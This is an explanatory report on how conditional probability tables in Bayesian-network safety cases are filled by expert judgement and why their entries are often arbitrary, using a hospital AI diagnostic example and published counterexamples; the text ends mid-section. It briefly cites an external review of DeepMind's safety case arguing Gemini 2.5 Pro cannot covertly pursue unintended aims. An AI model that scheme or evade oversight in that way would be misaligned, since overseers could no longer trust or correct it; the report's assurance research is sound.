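# Setting conditional probability tables by expert judgement in safety cases

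## Safety cases, Bayesian networks and the tables inside them

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. An assurance case has the same form but can address any property, such as security or reliability. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and makers of aircraft, cars and health software have since adopted them. Before safety cases, assurance mostly meant following design rules. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace the change to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that such rules gave developers little reason to assess their systems' safety comprehensively.

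Some engineers turn the safety case into a Bayesian network, a diagram from which they can calculate how confident to be that the system is safe enough. The result depends on conditional probability tables, which give the probability of each claim for every combination of true and false among the claims that bear on it. People have to fill in these tables and often make up the numbers.

### Claims, argument and evidence

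A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. The decision depends on the claim at the top of the case. Evidence is a record of something observed, tested or analysed. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the top claim, usually through several layers of smaller claims.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give an example from software testing. Three smaller claims support the claim that a test process is sound: the method for judging each test result is correct, the testers followed a sound procedure, and the software they tested is the software the customer will run. The smaller claims guarantee the larger one if the step between them is deductive, but only make it more believable if the step is inductive. Most safety cases contain inductive steps. Quantifying such a step requires stating how strongly the smaller claims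 support the larger one, for example in a conditional probability table.

A safety case also has a scope, the conditions under which its argument holds. A case for a diagnostic tool in one hospital may not hold in another with older patients or different scanners.

### Who writes it and who decides

According to Buhl and colleagues, the developer usually writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to the board, regulator or buyer who must decide. The UK Ministry of Defence follows a similar pattern. Under its guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), projects start the case at the concept stage, revise it as the design develops and submit it to the authorities whose approval they need.

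In England, manufacturers of health IT and the organisations that use it follow separate safety standards, which NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes. According to Oskrochi, a researcher at University College London, a hospital must not buy a digital product without the manufacturer's assurance or deploy it without the hospital's own. NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that the hospital may ask for the manufacturer's safety case report but must still assess the risks in its own setting. So the people who know how the developers tested a tool and the people who know how the wards will use it work for different organisations. NHS England is reviewing both standards, partly because they do not adequately address the risks of AI.

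For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, practice is much less settled. Developers write their own safety cases and usually decide whether to deploy the model too. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on a case published by Google DeepMind, which argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research. Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that AI safety cases tend to justify releasing a finished model, whereas engineers in other fields build the case from the start of development and maintain it until the system is retired.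 OpenAI thinks such cases are still far off, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called them an "aspirational north star".

### Why some people want a number

Most top claims in safety cases are yes-or-no statements. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Nobody can assert that without reservation, so the reader has to ask, as Diemert and Weber (2026) do in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, "do we believe the top-level claim is true?"

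Confidence is the probability that an assessor gives to a claim being true, and doubt is one minus confidence. This probability is subjective. It expresses the assessor's degree of belief, so two competent assessors with the same documents may give different figures.

Barrett and colleagues want the figure because it could help a developer see which doubts matter most, compare two ways of arguing for the same claim, and judge when further safety work is no longer worth its cost. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, add that many industries grade systems by risk and accept cheaper assurance for the less dangerous ones, and that a number helps to justify how much cheaper. Verbal estimates can also be misunderstood. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure.

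The argument against using numbers is that they make a guess look more precise than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby give the best-known example. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers were seriously worried about its seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left out much of what was unknown. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that assessors calculate a number only after they have checked that the argument is logically sound and answered the objections to it.

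### How a Bayesian network works

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain statements joined by arrows, with attached probabilities from which one can calculate the probability of any statement. Each arrow runs from a parent to a child, and the child's probability depends on which of its parents are true. The arrows never form a loop.

Safety-case diagrams often use "parent" and "child" the opposite way from Bayesian networks. The larger claim is the parent, and the claims that support it are its children. What Diemert and Weber call a parent claim would therefore be a child in a Bayesian network.

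The smallest useful network has two statements and one arrow. In *Formalising a Software Safety Case via Belief Networks*, Delic, Mazzanti and Strigini (1995) give the example of an inspection for a kind of bug that appears in 3% of software modules. The arrow runs from "the bug is present" to "the inspection raises an alarm". The inspection raises an alarm with probability 0.87 if the bug is present and 0.01 if it is absent. These are conditional probabilities, meaning that each gives the chance of one thing if another is true.

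Now suppose the inspection raises an alarm. Out of 10,000 modules, 300 contain the bug, and the inspection flags 261 of them. It also flags 97 of the 9,700 clean modules. Of the 358 flagged modules, 261 contain the bug, so the alarm raises the probability that the bug is present from 0.03 to 261/358, or about 0.73. This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, which gives the networks their name, to reason from effect to cause, against the direction of the arrow. Software does the same calculation across networks with many more nodes.

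Leaving out an arrow is also a claim about the world, and it may be wrong. If a statement has two parents, the claim is that once their states are known, nothing further back in the diagram changes its probability.

Not everyone agrees on how to turn a safety case into a network. In one method that Diemert and Weber describe, every claim in the argument becomes a node and every argument step gets a table. Bloomfield and Rushby object that an argument does not contain enough information for this. In their testing example, engineers derive both the system and the standard for judging its test results from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can make both faulty. The argument lists the claims about them side by side, as if they were independent, so someone who understands the engineering has to add the missing arrows to the network.

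### The conditional probability table

A conditional probability table, also called a node probability table, lists a child's probability for each combination of its parents' states. Each number in the table is called an entry. A statement without parents has a single probability.

When all the statements are yes-or-no, each extra parent doubles the number of combinations of parent states, so a child with *n* parents has 2^*n* combinations. Each combination needs only one entry, because the probability of "no" is whatever remains after "yes". Three parents therefore need 8 numbers, and ten parents need 1,024. Statements with more than two states need more numbers still. For example, a child with three states and three three-state parents needs 54.

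Real safety cases divide this work among many small tables. Diemert and Weber collected the sizes of six published cases and found an average of 144 claims and 110 items of evidence, with about 370 nodes in total when recorded objections are included. Each argument step typically had only one or two supporting claims. They estimate that assessing a case of about that size would still take up to 971 separate decisions, even with a method that uses a formula to fill each table from a few weights.

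### A hospital example

Consider a hospital that wants to use an AI tool for diagnosis. The network has three statements:

- S: the AI diagnostic tool is acceptably safe in this hospital.
- A: the test data represent the hospital's patients.
- B: clinicians catch the tool's errors.

Arrows run from A and B to S, so A and B are the parents and S is the child. The assessor gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.8, and treats them as independent, meaning that learning about one would not change the probability of the other. The numbers in this example are invented.

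Since S has two parents, its table has four entries, which are listed in the third column below. The fourth column gives the probability of each combination of parent states, found by multiplying the parents' individual probabilities because the parents are independent. The last column is the product of the third and fourth.

| A | B | Probability of S in this case | Probability of this case | Product |
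|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.99 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.7128 |
| true | false | 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1620 |
| false | true | 0.80 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.0640 |
| false | false | 0.20 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.0040 |

The four cases exclude one another and cover every possibility, so the probability of S is the sum of the last column:

P(S) = 0.7128 + 0.1620 + 0.0640 + 0.0040 = 0.9428

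Confidence that the tool is acceptably safe is about 94%, and doubt is 5.72%. The top row has 0.99 rather than 1 because there may be problems that the network omits, such as a bad software update. The bottom row has 0.20 rather than 0 because the tool might still be safe.

The same table shows how new information would change confidence. If an audit found that clinicians do not catch the tool's errors, only the two rows with B false would still apply, and confidence would become 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.83.

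### Confidence and the probability of an accident

The figure 0.9428 is the assessor's confidence in a claim, not the chance that a patient comes to no harm. The claim itself may contain a probability. Buhl and colleagues give a sample limit for an AI system under which risk becomes unacceptable once the yearly probability of an event killing at least 1,000 people reaches one in ten million. An assessor could be 60% or 99% confident that a system stays below that same limit.

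Barrett and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting. A forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow, and past records show that such predictions come true 95% of the time. That 95% measures how far to trust the forecast. It is separate from the content of the forecast, even if the forecast is itself a probability.

The two quantities do meet when someone has to decide, because a claim that turns out to be false may mean a dangerous system. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, work out the worst case. Suppose an expert has doubt *x* about the claim that a system fails on fewer than a fraction *y* of the occasions when it has to work. If the claim is true, the failure probability is at most *y*. If it is false, the worst possibility is that the system always fails. The chance of failure on a randomly chosen occasion is then no more than

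(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

Suppose the hospital defines "acceptably safe" as fewer than one harmful error in 10,000 patients. With *x* = 0.0572 and *y* = 0.0001, the bound is about 0.0573, or one patient in 17. Almost all of it comes from the doubt, *x*. The true figure would surely be far lower, since hardly any unsafe tool harms every patient, but the 0.9428 confidence does not show how much lower. To get a bound of one in 1,000 with the same definition, the hospital would need about 99.91% confidence.

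### Where an entry comes from

An entry can come from data, from logic or from judgement, and the three need different kinds of checking.

Setting a probability from data means counting past cases. The 0.87 in the bug example comes from counting how often the method found bugs that were there in past inspections. The cases counted have to be similar enough to the present one, and it already takes some judgement to decide whether they are.

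Logic supplies the entries that follow from definitions or from a mathematical model. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses conditional probability tables to encode the gates of a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a large one. With an AND gate, the large failure happens only if all the smaller ones do, so its probability is 1 for that combination and 0 for every other. Delic and colleagues fill a whole table from a formula. If a program fails on a fraction *p* of demands and the tests are independent, it passes *N* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. A program that fails once in 1,000 demands passes 500 tests in a row with probability 0.61. This calculation needs no expert judgement, but the assumption that the tests are independent can still be challenged.

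Expert judgement supplies the remaining entries. ASEMS lists judgemental information, alongside test results and historical records, among the kinds of evidence a safety case may contain. A single table can combine definition, measurement and judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby give one for the probability that a system passes its tests, depending on whether the system and the standard for judging the results are each correct. When both are correct, the entry is 100%, which follows more or less from what "correct" means. When the system is faulty but the standard is correct, the entry is 5%, which engineers could in principle measure by planting known faults. When the standard is incorrect, the entries are 50% for a correct system and 30% for a faulty one, and only judgement seems able to supply these. Bloomfield and Rushby say they "plucked from the air" the numbers in the example.

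The hospital's tables are harder to fill in. It could collect data on how often its clinicians overrule the tool when the tool is wrong, and use them to support its figure for B. But the table for S gives the probability that the tool is acceptably safe under each combination of conditions, such as unrepresentative test data and vigilant clinicians. Nobody keeps records of hospitals sorted in that way, and the probabilities don't follow from a definition, so all four entries would have to come from judgement.

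## Why the numbers are often arbitrary

The hospital has no records to fill in its table from. Most people who have published networks for safety cases were in much the same position, and several admit it. Bloomfield and Rushby made up the numbers in their software-testing example and say that these "cannot be considered realistic".

People call a number arbitrary for three different reasons, however, and some are more serious than others.

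Sometimes the author has invented the number to show how a method works, as with the four entries in the hospital's table. An invented number is harmless in an example that readers know is invented, but it becomes a fault once someone bases a decision on it.

Sometimes the author has chosen the number for a real system but recorded no reason for it. The number may be an excellent estimate, but a reviewer cannot tell. A later assessor who learns something new about the system also cannot tell whether the number already accounts for it.

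Sometimes a competent person has judged the number carefully and written down why, but another competent person could reasonably have chosen a different one. Suppose the hospital asks two radiologists how probable it is that the tool is acceptably safe if the test data are representative but clinicians miss its errors. One answers 0.90 because the tool made few errors in testing, and the other answers 0.80 because most of those errors were missed cancers. They may still disagree after examining each other's reasons.

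A better procedure would get rid of invented numbers and missing reasons, but not the radiologists' disagreement, which comes with any use of judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, think expert judgement will inevitably keep an important role in such cases, because much of the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the system.

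### What authors say about their own tables

The plainest admission of arbitrary numbers in an applied network is in *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (Lin and Dinh, 2020). The paper assesses whether a computer simulation predicts the force of floodwater on a nuclear plant's structures well enough for safety analysis. One of its tables gives the probability that experimental data apply to the real plant. It has three parents: whether the experiment involves the relevant physics, whether its scale is sufficient, and whether its measurements are accurate enough. The probability is 100% if all three hold and 0% if the physics is irrelevant. It is 60% if only the measurements fall short, 20% if only the scale does, and 5% if both do.

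Lin and Dinh have reasons for the order of the entries in their table, but they describe the sizes as "arbitrarily assigned". Earlier research led them to put the last three entries below 100%, and they assume that insufficient scale does more damage than poor measurements.

The sizes of the entries affect the result, even when their order stays the same. In one of Lin and Dinh's examples, the simulation matches the experiment well, but the experiment's scale is insufficient, so the data apply with probability 0.20. The simulation is certainly adequate if the data apply, and has a 0.25 probability of being adequate if they don't. Confidence in the simulation is then 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40. Changing the 0.20 entry to 0.40 would have kept the same order but raised the result to 0.55. Lin and Dinh reply to critics that crude methods are acceptable for an early-stage demonstration, and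 that users should refine the parameters as they gather evidence.

Other authors fill their tables with a formula, so they have to justify the formula's inputs instead. *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, by Denney, Pai and Habli, uses weighted averages. Its example is an experimental NASA drone whose autopilot has to calculate the angle at which the wing meets the air. Each node in the network represents confidence in something and has five states, from "very low" to "very high", each covering a fifth of the scale from 0 to 1. The assessor gives each parent a weight. For any combination of parent states, the weighted average of the parents' values becomes the centre of a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 1. The share of the area under the curve that lies within each fifth of the scale is the probability that the child is in that state. The curve's variance is one divided by the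 sum of the weights, so larger weights make the curve narrower.

For instance, confidence that the calculation is correct depends on confidence in a mathematical proof and confidence in the specification. Denney and his co-authors give each a weight of 100, so the variance is 1/200, or 0.005. Suppose confidence in the proof is very high and confidence in the specification is medium. The middles of those bands are 0.9 and 0.5, so the curve is centred on their average, 0.7. Confidence in the calculation is then "high" with a probability of about 0.84, and "medium" or "very high" with a probability of about 0.08 each. This method fills all 125 entries in the table from two weights.

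Denney and colleagues give no reason for choosing weights of 100. Weights of 10 would keep the two parents equally important, but would increase the variance to 0.05 and lower the probability of "high" from 0.84 to about 0.38. Averaging also lets a strong parent make up for a failed one, even when the claim needs both. In an unfinished draft of their paper, Denney and colleagues list justifying the tables and the weights among the open challenges, and ask whether the conditional probabilities are "representative of the true likelihood".

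Gattani's master's thesis at the University of Maryland, *Experimental Design using Bayesian Network Simulation-based Assurance Cases* (2023), is meant to help engineers plan tests before they have any results. A formula fills the table from two numbers, the chance that a working algorithm succeeds in a single trial and the chance that a faulty one does. Gattani assumes that such starting probabilities are accurate but acknowledges that this may not always hold. Gattani also varies them, and the second number, for which the thesis uses both 1% and 75%, matters a great deal. Suppose an algorithm passes if it succeeds in at least two of three trials. A faulty algorithm would then pass about 0.03% of the time if the second number is 1%, and 84% of the time if it is 75%.

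*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* describes a network for a self-parking car. One of its tables comes from a measure of how well the training data cover the relevant situations. For several others, experts typically define the first version, which engineers can later refine with observations or simulations. The paper does not describe these figures as arbitrary, but it also does not name the experts or explain how they arrived at them. The figures may be sound, but a reviewer would have no record of the reasoning to check.

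The judgements in an older nuclear network are better supported. Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues describe the network in *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*. They built it with an independent assessor who advised a safety authority on whether to license such systems. The assessor filled in most of the tables directly from experience, but for several nodes started from frequencies in earlier safety cases and then corrected for oddities in the small sample. An assessor who had worked on other cases might well have produced different numbers, and no procedure removes that kind of disagreement. The assessor also kept the identities of the earlier systems confidential, even from the co-authors, so nobody else could check the frequencies.

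### Where the arbitrariness comes from

The most obvious cause is a lack of data. A new system has no history of failures, and a very safe one takes a long time to build one up. Denney and colleagues say this shortage is part of the reason most safety arguments contain no numbers, especially where the safety-critical functions are in software. Experiments do not always fill the gap. Lin and Dinh point out that tests under real reactor conditions are so difficult and expensive that engineers usually have to rely on small-scale ones. Of the two experiments they had for their flood simulation, one supported it and the other was too small in scale to be conclusive. They therefore scored each experiment for quality and relevance and turned the scores into conditional probabilities, which introduced more judgements.

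Even with plentiful data, some rows of a table would be empty because nobody has seen those combinations. Safety cases make this worse because people write them to show that the supporting claims are true and that the top claim follows from them. The writers have little reason to discuss how safe the system would be if two of those claims were false, and a responsible organisation would try to fix the problems before anyone could observe their effect. The hospital, for example, would not knowingly use a tool tested on unrepresentative data, with inattentive clinicians, to find the probabilities for the bottom row. Gattani calls it "challenging and unreliable" to assign probabilities to cases in which supporting claims are known to be false.

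Filling in the tables also takes a lot of work. In the nuclear network, the node for the quality of the design process had five possible states and five parents, whose states could combine in 162 ways. Its table therefore had 810 entries, and the assessor had to supply 648 of them. The assessor never completed the table to their own satisfaction, and Fenton and colleagues had to assume fixed states for most of the parents to get any results at all. They also report that assessors may feel uneasy about expressing their uncertainty as probabilities and that the size of the tables strains their concentration.

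People under that kind of pressure take shortcuts. Another table in the same network gave the probabilities that the plant operator's own check of the computer system's specification would raise no issues, a few or many. These depended on the quality of the check, which had three states, and the adequacy of the specification, which had five, from "awful" to "wonderful". The assessor judged nine of the 15 combinations. For a first version of the other six, the team took a point 15% of the way from the nearest extreme towards "OK". This produced entries such as 0.7725. A reader who saw that figure alone might think someone had measured it, but all four decimal places come from the choice of 15%.

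Vague states cause trouble even when there are few entries. In the nuclear network, the designers' previous experience is a count of similar systems already licensed: none, one or more than one. Two assessors with the same records should agree on that count, but they may disagree on whether the designers' reputation is "doubtful", "average" or "good". The five grades for the specification have written definitions, but Fenton and colleagues warn that these combine whether the document has safety problems with how clearly it is written. A specification is "awful" if it plainly has real problems and "unsatisfactory" if it may have some that are hard to identify. "Unsatisfactory" is not obviously better than "awful", yet the 15% shortcut treats it as a small step from "awful" towards "OK".

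The drone network has a similar problem at the top of its scale, where "very high" confidence covers everything from 0.8 to 1. A component that engineers trust at 81% gets the same rating as one they trust at 99.99%. In the hospital example, one person may take "clinicians catch the tool's errors" to mean every error, and another may take it to mean nine in ten. They would then enter different probabilities even if they agreed about the tool.

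Software can also supply numbers that nobody chose. Fenton and colleagues note that programs such as Hugin can automatically rescale probabilities that do not add up to 1. Suppose an expert means to enter 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three states but types 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The program would change these to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. All three entries would then be wrong, but they would add up to 1, so the total would no longer show that there had been a mistake. If a program starts every new table with equal probabilities, an entry that someone forgot to change is just as hard to spot.

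Finally, engineers may copy numbers from worked examples. A newcomer who wants to use weighted averages will find weights of 100 in a published paper and may see no reason to change them. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because a copied entry looks the same as a considered one. The literature makes copying easy. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve methods and found that their proponents usually offer an illustrative example with a plausible result, not a test of whether the method works. The example is then both the only evidence for the method and the obvious template for using it.

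### Do the exact values matter?

Bloomfield and Rushby defend their invented numbers by arguing that, in a real case, estimating the probabilities forces people to think seriously about how the claims depend on one another. They say the relationships among the values matter more than the values themselves, and assessors can explore these relationships by changing one part of the network and watching what happens to the rest. In the testing example, this showed them that the standard for judging test results was a weak point, so they added a check on whether the specification is testable. Similarly, Fenton and colleagues would count a network as useful if the assessor learned something by building it or could use it to lay out detailed assumptions for other experts to discuss. They saw some evidence of this, even though their network was incomplete.

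The defence works well for the testing example. With a correct standard, a correct system is 20 times as likely to pass its tests as a faulty one, and with an incorrect standard it is less than twice as likely. Someone could change those entries a good deal and still conclude that the standard deserves attention.

For the hospital, a small change to one invented probability can reverse the advice. Suppose the hospital can afford to ensure either that the test data are representative or that clinicians catch the tool's errors, and wants to know which would raise confidence more. Ensuring that the data are representative raises confidence from 0.9428 to 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.972. Ensuring that clinicians catch errors raises it to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.971, so improving the data is the slightly better choice. But if the entry for unrepresentative data and vigilant clinicians is changed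 from 0.80 to 0.85, an equally invented number, ensuring that clinicians catch errors gives 0.976 and becomes the better choice.

So the relationships depend on the values too. A what-if exercise reliably finds the weakest point only if the same point remains weakest when each doubtful entry is varied across the range a competent person might defend. Lin and Dinh tried something like this by varying twelve inputs from 0 to 1. The match between simulation and experiment affected the result most, so they learned where better evidence would be worth having. The exercise could not show whether 20% was the right entry for insufficient scale.

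Comparing two arguments is more demanding than looking for weak points in one. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on software that supports Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, rules out using the calculated doubt for overall decisions. It recommends the figure for tracking strong and weak parts of an argument, and for comparing arguments when less dangerous systems may have cheaper assurance. But justifying the removal of an expensive test requires knowing how much confidence would be lost, which depends directly on the entries and can't be worked out from relationships alone.

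The defence fails altogether when the result has to pass a threshold. Suppose the hospital will deploy the tool only if confidence reaches 95%. At 0.9428, it will not deploy the tool. Raising the entry for representative data and inattentive clinicians from 0.90 to 0.95 increases confidence to 0.9518, so the hospital will deploy it. The order of the four entries, the arrows, the tool and the hospital are all the same as before.

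The same problem arises when the parking network is used while the car is moving. Its designers connected it to the vehicle's controls in a simulator, where software recalculates confidence as the weather and speed change. If the car is meant to slow down or stop when confidence falls below a threshold, the values in the tables determine when that happens. An engineer who sets the threshold needs a reason for each table entry that could move confidence from one side of it to the other.

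## How unfounded tables mislead a safety decision

Suppose the hospital asks a second assessor to fill in the table for S. This assessor has the same diagram and evidence as the first, and gives the parents the same probabilities, 0.9 that the test data represent the hospital's patients (A) and 0.8 that clinicians catch the tool's errors (B). The two assessors differ only in the four entries they put in the table.

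| A | B | Probability of this case | First assessor's entry | Second assessor's entry | Effect on P(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.95 | −0.0288 |
| true | false | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.0540 |
| false | true | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.0240 |
| false | false | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.0030 |

Confidence that the tool is acceptably safe falls from 0.9428 to 0.833, so doubt nearly triples, from 5.72% to 16.7%. About half of the change comes from the second row, where the data are representative but clinicians miss errors. The second assessor's 0.60 is defensible, because someone who regards clinicians as the main safeguard against the tool's mistakes would choose a figure well below 0.90.

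The two tables lead to different decisions. If the hospital requires 90% confidence, it will deploy the tool on the first assessor's table but not on the second's. In the worst case described earlier, where a tool that is not acceptably safe harms everyone, the bound on the chance of harm rises from one patient in 17 to one in six. The advice on spending changes too. On the first table, ensuring representative data was slightly better than ensuring vigilant clinicians. On the second, ensuring vigilant clinicians is better, because it would raise confidence to 0.905, compared with 0.88 for representative data.

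If an audit found that the test data were unrepresentative, the first assessor's confidence would fall to 0.68 and the second's to 0.41.

### Why a reader of the result cannot tell

The previous section showed that with a threshold of 0.95, the hospital could turn a refusal into an approval by raising one entry from 0.90 to 0.95, which gives 0.9518. Raising the 0.80 entry to 0.90 would also work, giving 0.9508, as would raising the top entry from 0.99 to 1, which gives exactly 0.95.

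A reader who sees only "0.9518" cannot work out the table entries, because countless combinations of the four entries and two parent probabilities give the same result. The reader also cannot tell whether the assessor believed 0.95 from the start or entered 0.90 and raised it after seeing the tool fail. Publishing the table would reveal the entries but not whether the assessor had changed them, since 0.95 looks as reasonable there as 0.90. The reader would also need the earlier value and the reason for the change.

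Revising an entry after seeing the result can be honest, because a surprising result sometimes exposes a mistake. But an assessor who rechecks the table only when the result is too low will tend to correct the mistakes that lowered it and leave the others. The temptation to do this arises in ordinary use. Graydon and Holloway quote a paper by Hobbs and Lloyd, who propose writing safety arguments as Bayesian networks and warn that the first result probably "will not be to the liking of the analyst". Hobbs and Lloyd suggest calculating where an improvement would raise confidence most. That is sensible if the analyst then gathers more evidence on that point, but the analyst could also use the calculation to find which entry to adjust to raise the result most.

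Few of the methods that Graydon and Holloway reviewed come with a clear rule for how much confidence is enough. Without one, a reader does not know whether 80% confidence is far too little or plenty, and an organisation can choose the threshold after it has seen the figure.

### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

The hospital's tables are invented, so they show only that such problems can happen. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, looked for similar problems in published methods. They found twelve methods in fifteen papers. Five use Bayesian networks, one uses weighted averages, and six use Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it, which records how much belief supports a claim, how much opposes it, and how much remains uncommitted.

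For each method, they recorded its proponents' claims and evidence, then tried to reproduce the published example. Next they changed a detail that should greatly affect the result, or one that should not affect it at all, and recalculated. Where possible they kept the original weights and rules, so that nobody could easily dismiss a strange result as misuse of the method.

They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve, including three of the five Bayesian methods. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce. They did not understand the statements in the third, by Hobbs and Lloyd, well enough to construct a fair variant.

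One counterexample uses the NASA drone network by Denney and colleagues, which fills its tables with weighted averages. In this network, confidence in the drone's safety claim depends on whether a pitot probe (a sensor in the airflow) rarely fails, whether the calculation is correct, and whether the remaining gaps in the argument are acceptable. Graydon and Holloway had to reconstruct some inputs by trial and error, and matched the published results to within a percentage point. They then supposed that engineers had seen the probe fail more often than the claim allows.

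| Confidence in the claim | Original example | Probe fails too often |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 23.3% | – |
| High | 64.0% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 12.5% | 59.8% |
| Low | – | 5.3% |

The drone depends on the probe, yet a failing probe lowers the most probable grade only from "high" to "medium". In the reconstruction, the probe has a quarter of the total weight, so even its complete failure cannot lower the average by more than a quarter of the scale. The good evidence about the software masks the bad evidence about the probe. Other weights would change only the size of the drop. The formula produced the "medium" grade, and no expert judged that the drone would be moderately safe with a failing probe.

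Graydon and Holloway found masking of this kind, of either missing or contrary evidence, in six of the twelve methods.

In another Bayesian method, by Zhao and colleagues, the fault lies in a table of just four entries. The example argues that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, which has probability 0.9. The argument also needs its premises to be adequate. That depends on whether the list of hazards is complete and whether information about any missing hazards is obtainable. The entry is 0.8 if the list is incomplete and the information is obtainable, and 1 in the other three cases. Everything else in the example is certain, so

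P(safe) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × P(list incomplete) × P(information obtainable))

Zhao and colleagues were 85% confident that the list was complete, and their network gave 89.5% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway found that raising the 85% to 99.9% increased confidence in safety to 90.0%, and that cutting it to 0.1% reduced confidence in safety to 86.4%. So an assessor who was almost sure that the list had gaps would still be 86% confident that the system was safe.

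These results require a 20% probability that the missing information is obtainable, but the NASA report prints 85%, apparently by mistake. With 85%, the lowest result would be 74.7%, which is still implausibly high. The result cannot fall below 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, whatever anyone thinks of the hazard list, because the smallest entry in the table is 0.8. The table also treats an incomplete list as harmless if nobody could have obtained the missing information, although a hazard that nobody could have known about can still kill people. Zhao and colleagues called the table "very arbitrary" and wrote that experts and stakeholders should discuss it in practice.

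Both examples go wrong in the cases where a supporting claim is false. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, identify these cases as a general weakness of Bayesian methods and propose a method that avoids them. The entries for these cases are hard to estimate, and if they are set too high, confidence stays high even when a crucial premise is false. In the hospital's first table, 0.23 of the 0.9428 comes from the three rows in which at least one parent is false.

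Better table entries cannot always solve the problem. A third Bayesian counterexample tests a suggestion from a 1999 manual by the SERENE project, to make safety depend on two parent nodes, how often failures occur and how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same four failure frequencies and the same four severities. In the good system the most frequent failure is the least severe, and in the bad one it is the most severe. The expected harm from the bad system is about a million times greater, but the network gives both systems identical results. Because the network keeps frequencies and severities in separate nodes, it loses the information about which severity goes with which frequency, and no table for the child node can restore it.

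The results of three of the twelve methods also depended on how engineers divided up the hazards. Yamamoto's method uses weighted averages, with scores from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied). Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with ten hazards. Nine had excellent evidence, and the tenth had only an engineer's opinion that the protection was probably inadequate. The safety claim scored 1.85. When they described the nine well-controlled hazards as one broad hazard, the score fell to 1.25, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed.

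Bloomfield and Rushby consider this type of example contrived. They argue that claims usually divide naturally and that confidence in each part should change with the division. For instance, if someone splits one test campaign into ten, each part deserves less confidence than the whole. This argument is good for test campaigns but weaker for hazards, because engineers have some freedom to treat two dangerous states as one hazard or two.

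### What the counterexamples establish

A counterexample shows that a method cannot be trusted in every case, but not how often it fails or whether assessors would do better without it. Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that a method could give poor results in extreme cases and still be accurate enough in most, but they argue that its proponents would have to demonstrate this accuracy by studying how typical analysts perform on typical arguments, and that worked examples cannot demonstrate it.

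Their study has other limits. They searched widely but not systematically, so nine out of twelve is not an estimate of the failure rate among all such methods. They also judged for themselves which results were implausible, without accident records to check them against. Few readers will disagree with them about a drone whose probe keeps failing, but milder cases would be harder to judge.

One of their hazard examples, for a Dempster–Shafer method, also contains an error. They report that support for the safety claim falls from 0.765 to 0.079 when 19 well-controlled hazards are combined into one. The second figure comes from dividing by the original 21 hazards when only three remain. The correct figure is 0.555, so the method is still sensitive to how hazards are grouped, but much less than they report.

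Bloomfield and Rushby offer a more fundamental reply. They check the argument's logic before any calculation, so assessors would have stopped at the failing probe or the incomplete hazard list. This is a good defence against contrary evidence that everyone has noticed. It would not help the hospital, whose assessors accept the same claims and evidence but disagree about the table entries, which a check of the logic does not test.

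### When good news lowers confidence

In the masking examples, bad news has too little effect. A table can also make good news lower confidence in a system. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies an argument that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The argument has two lines of support, or legs, that look independent. In one, the system passes a long series of tests, and in the other, engineers prove logically that the software matches its specification. Regulators and standards have encouraged such arguments, which are meant to hold even if one leg has a flaw.

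The proof leg gives little assurance if the specification is wrong, and the testing leg gives little if the standard for judging test results is wrong. As in the software-testing example, the two faults may share a cause. Littlewood and Wright built a network that includes both faults and wrote its tables as formulas with twelve adjustable parameters, so that they could see how each parameter affects the result.

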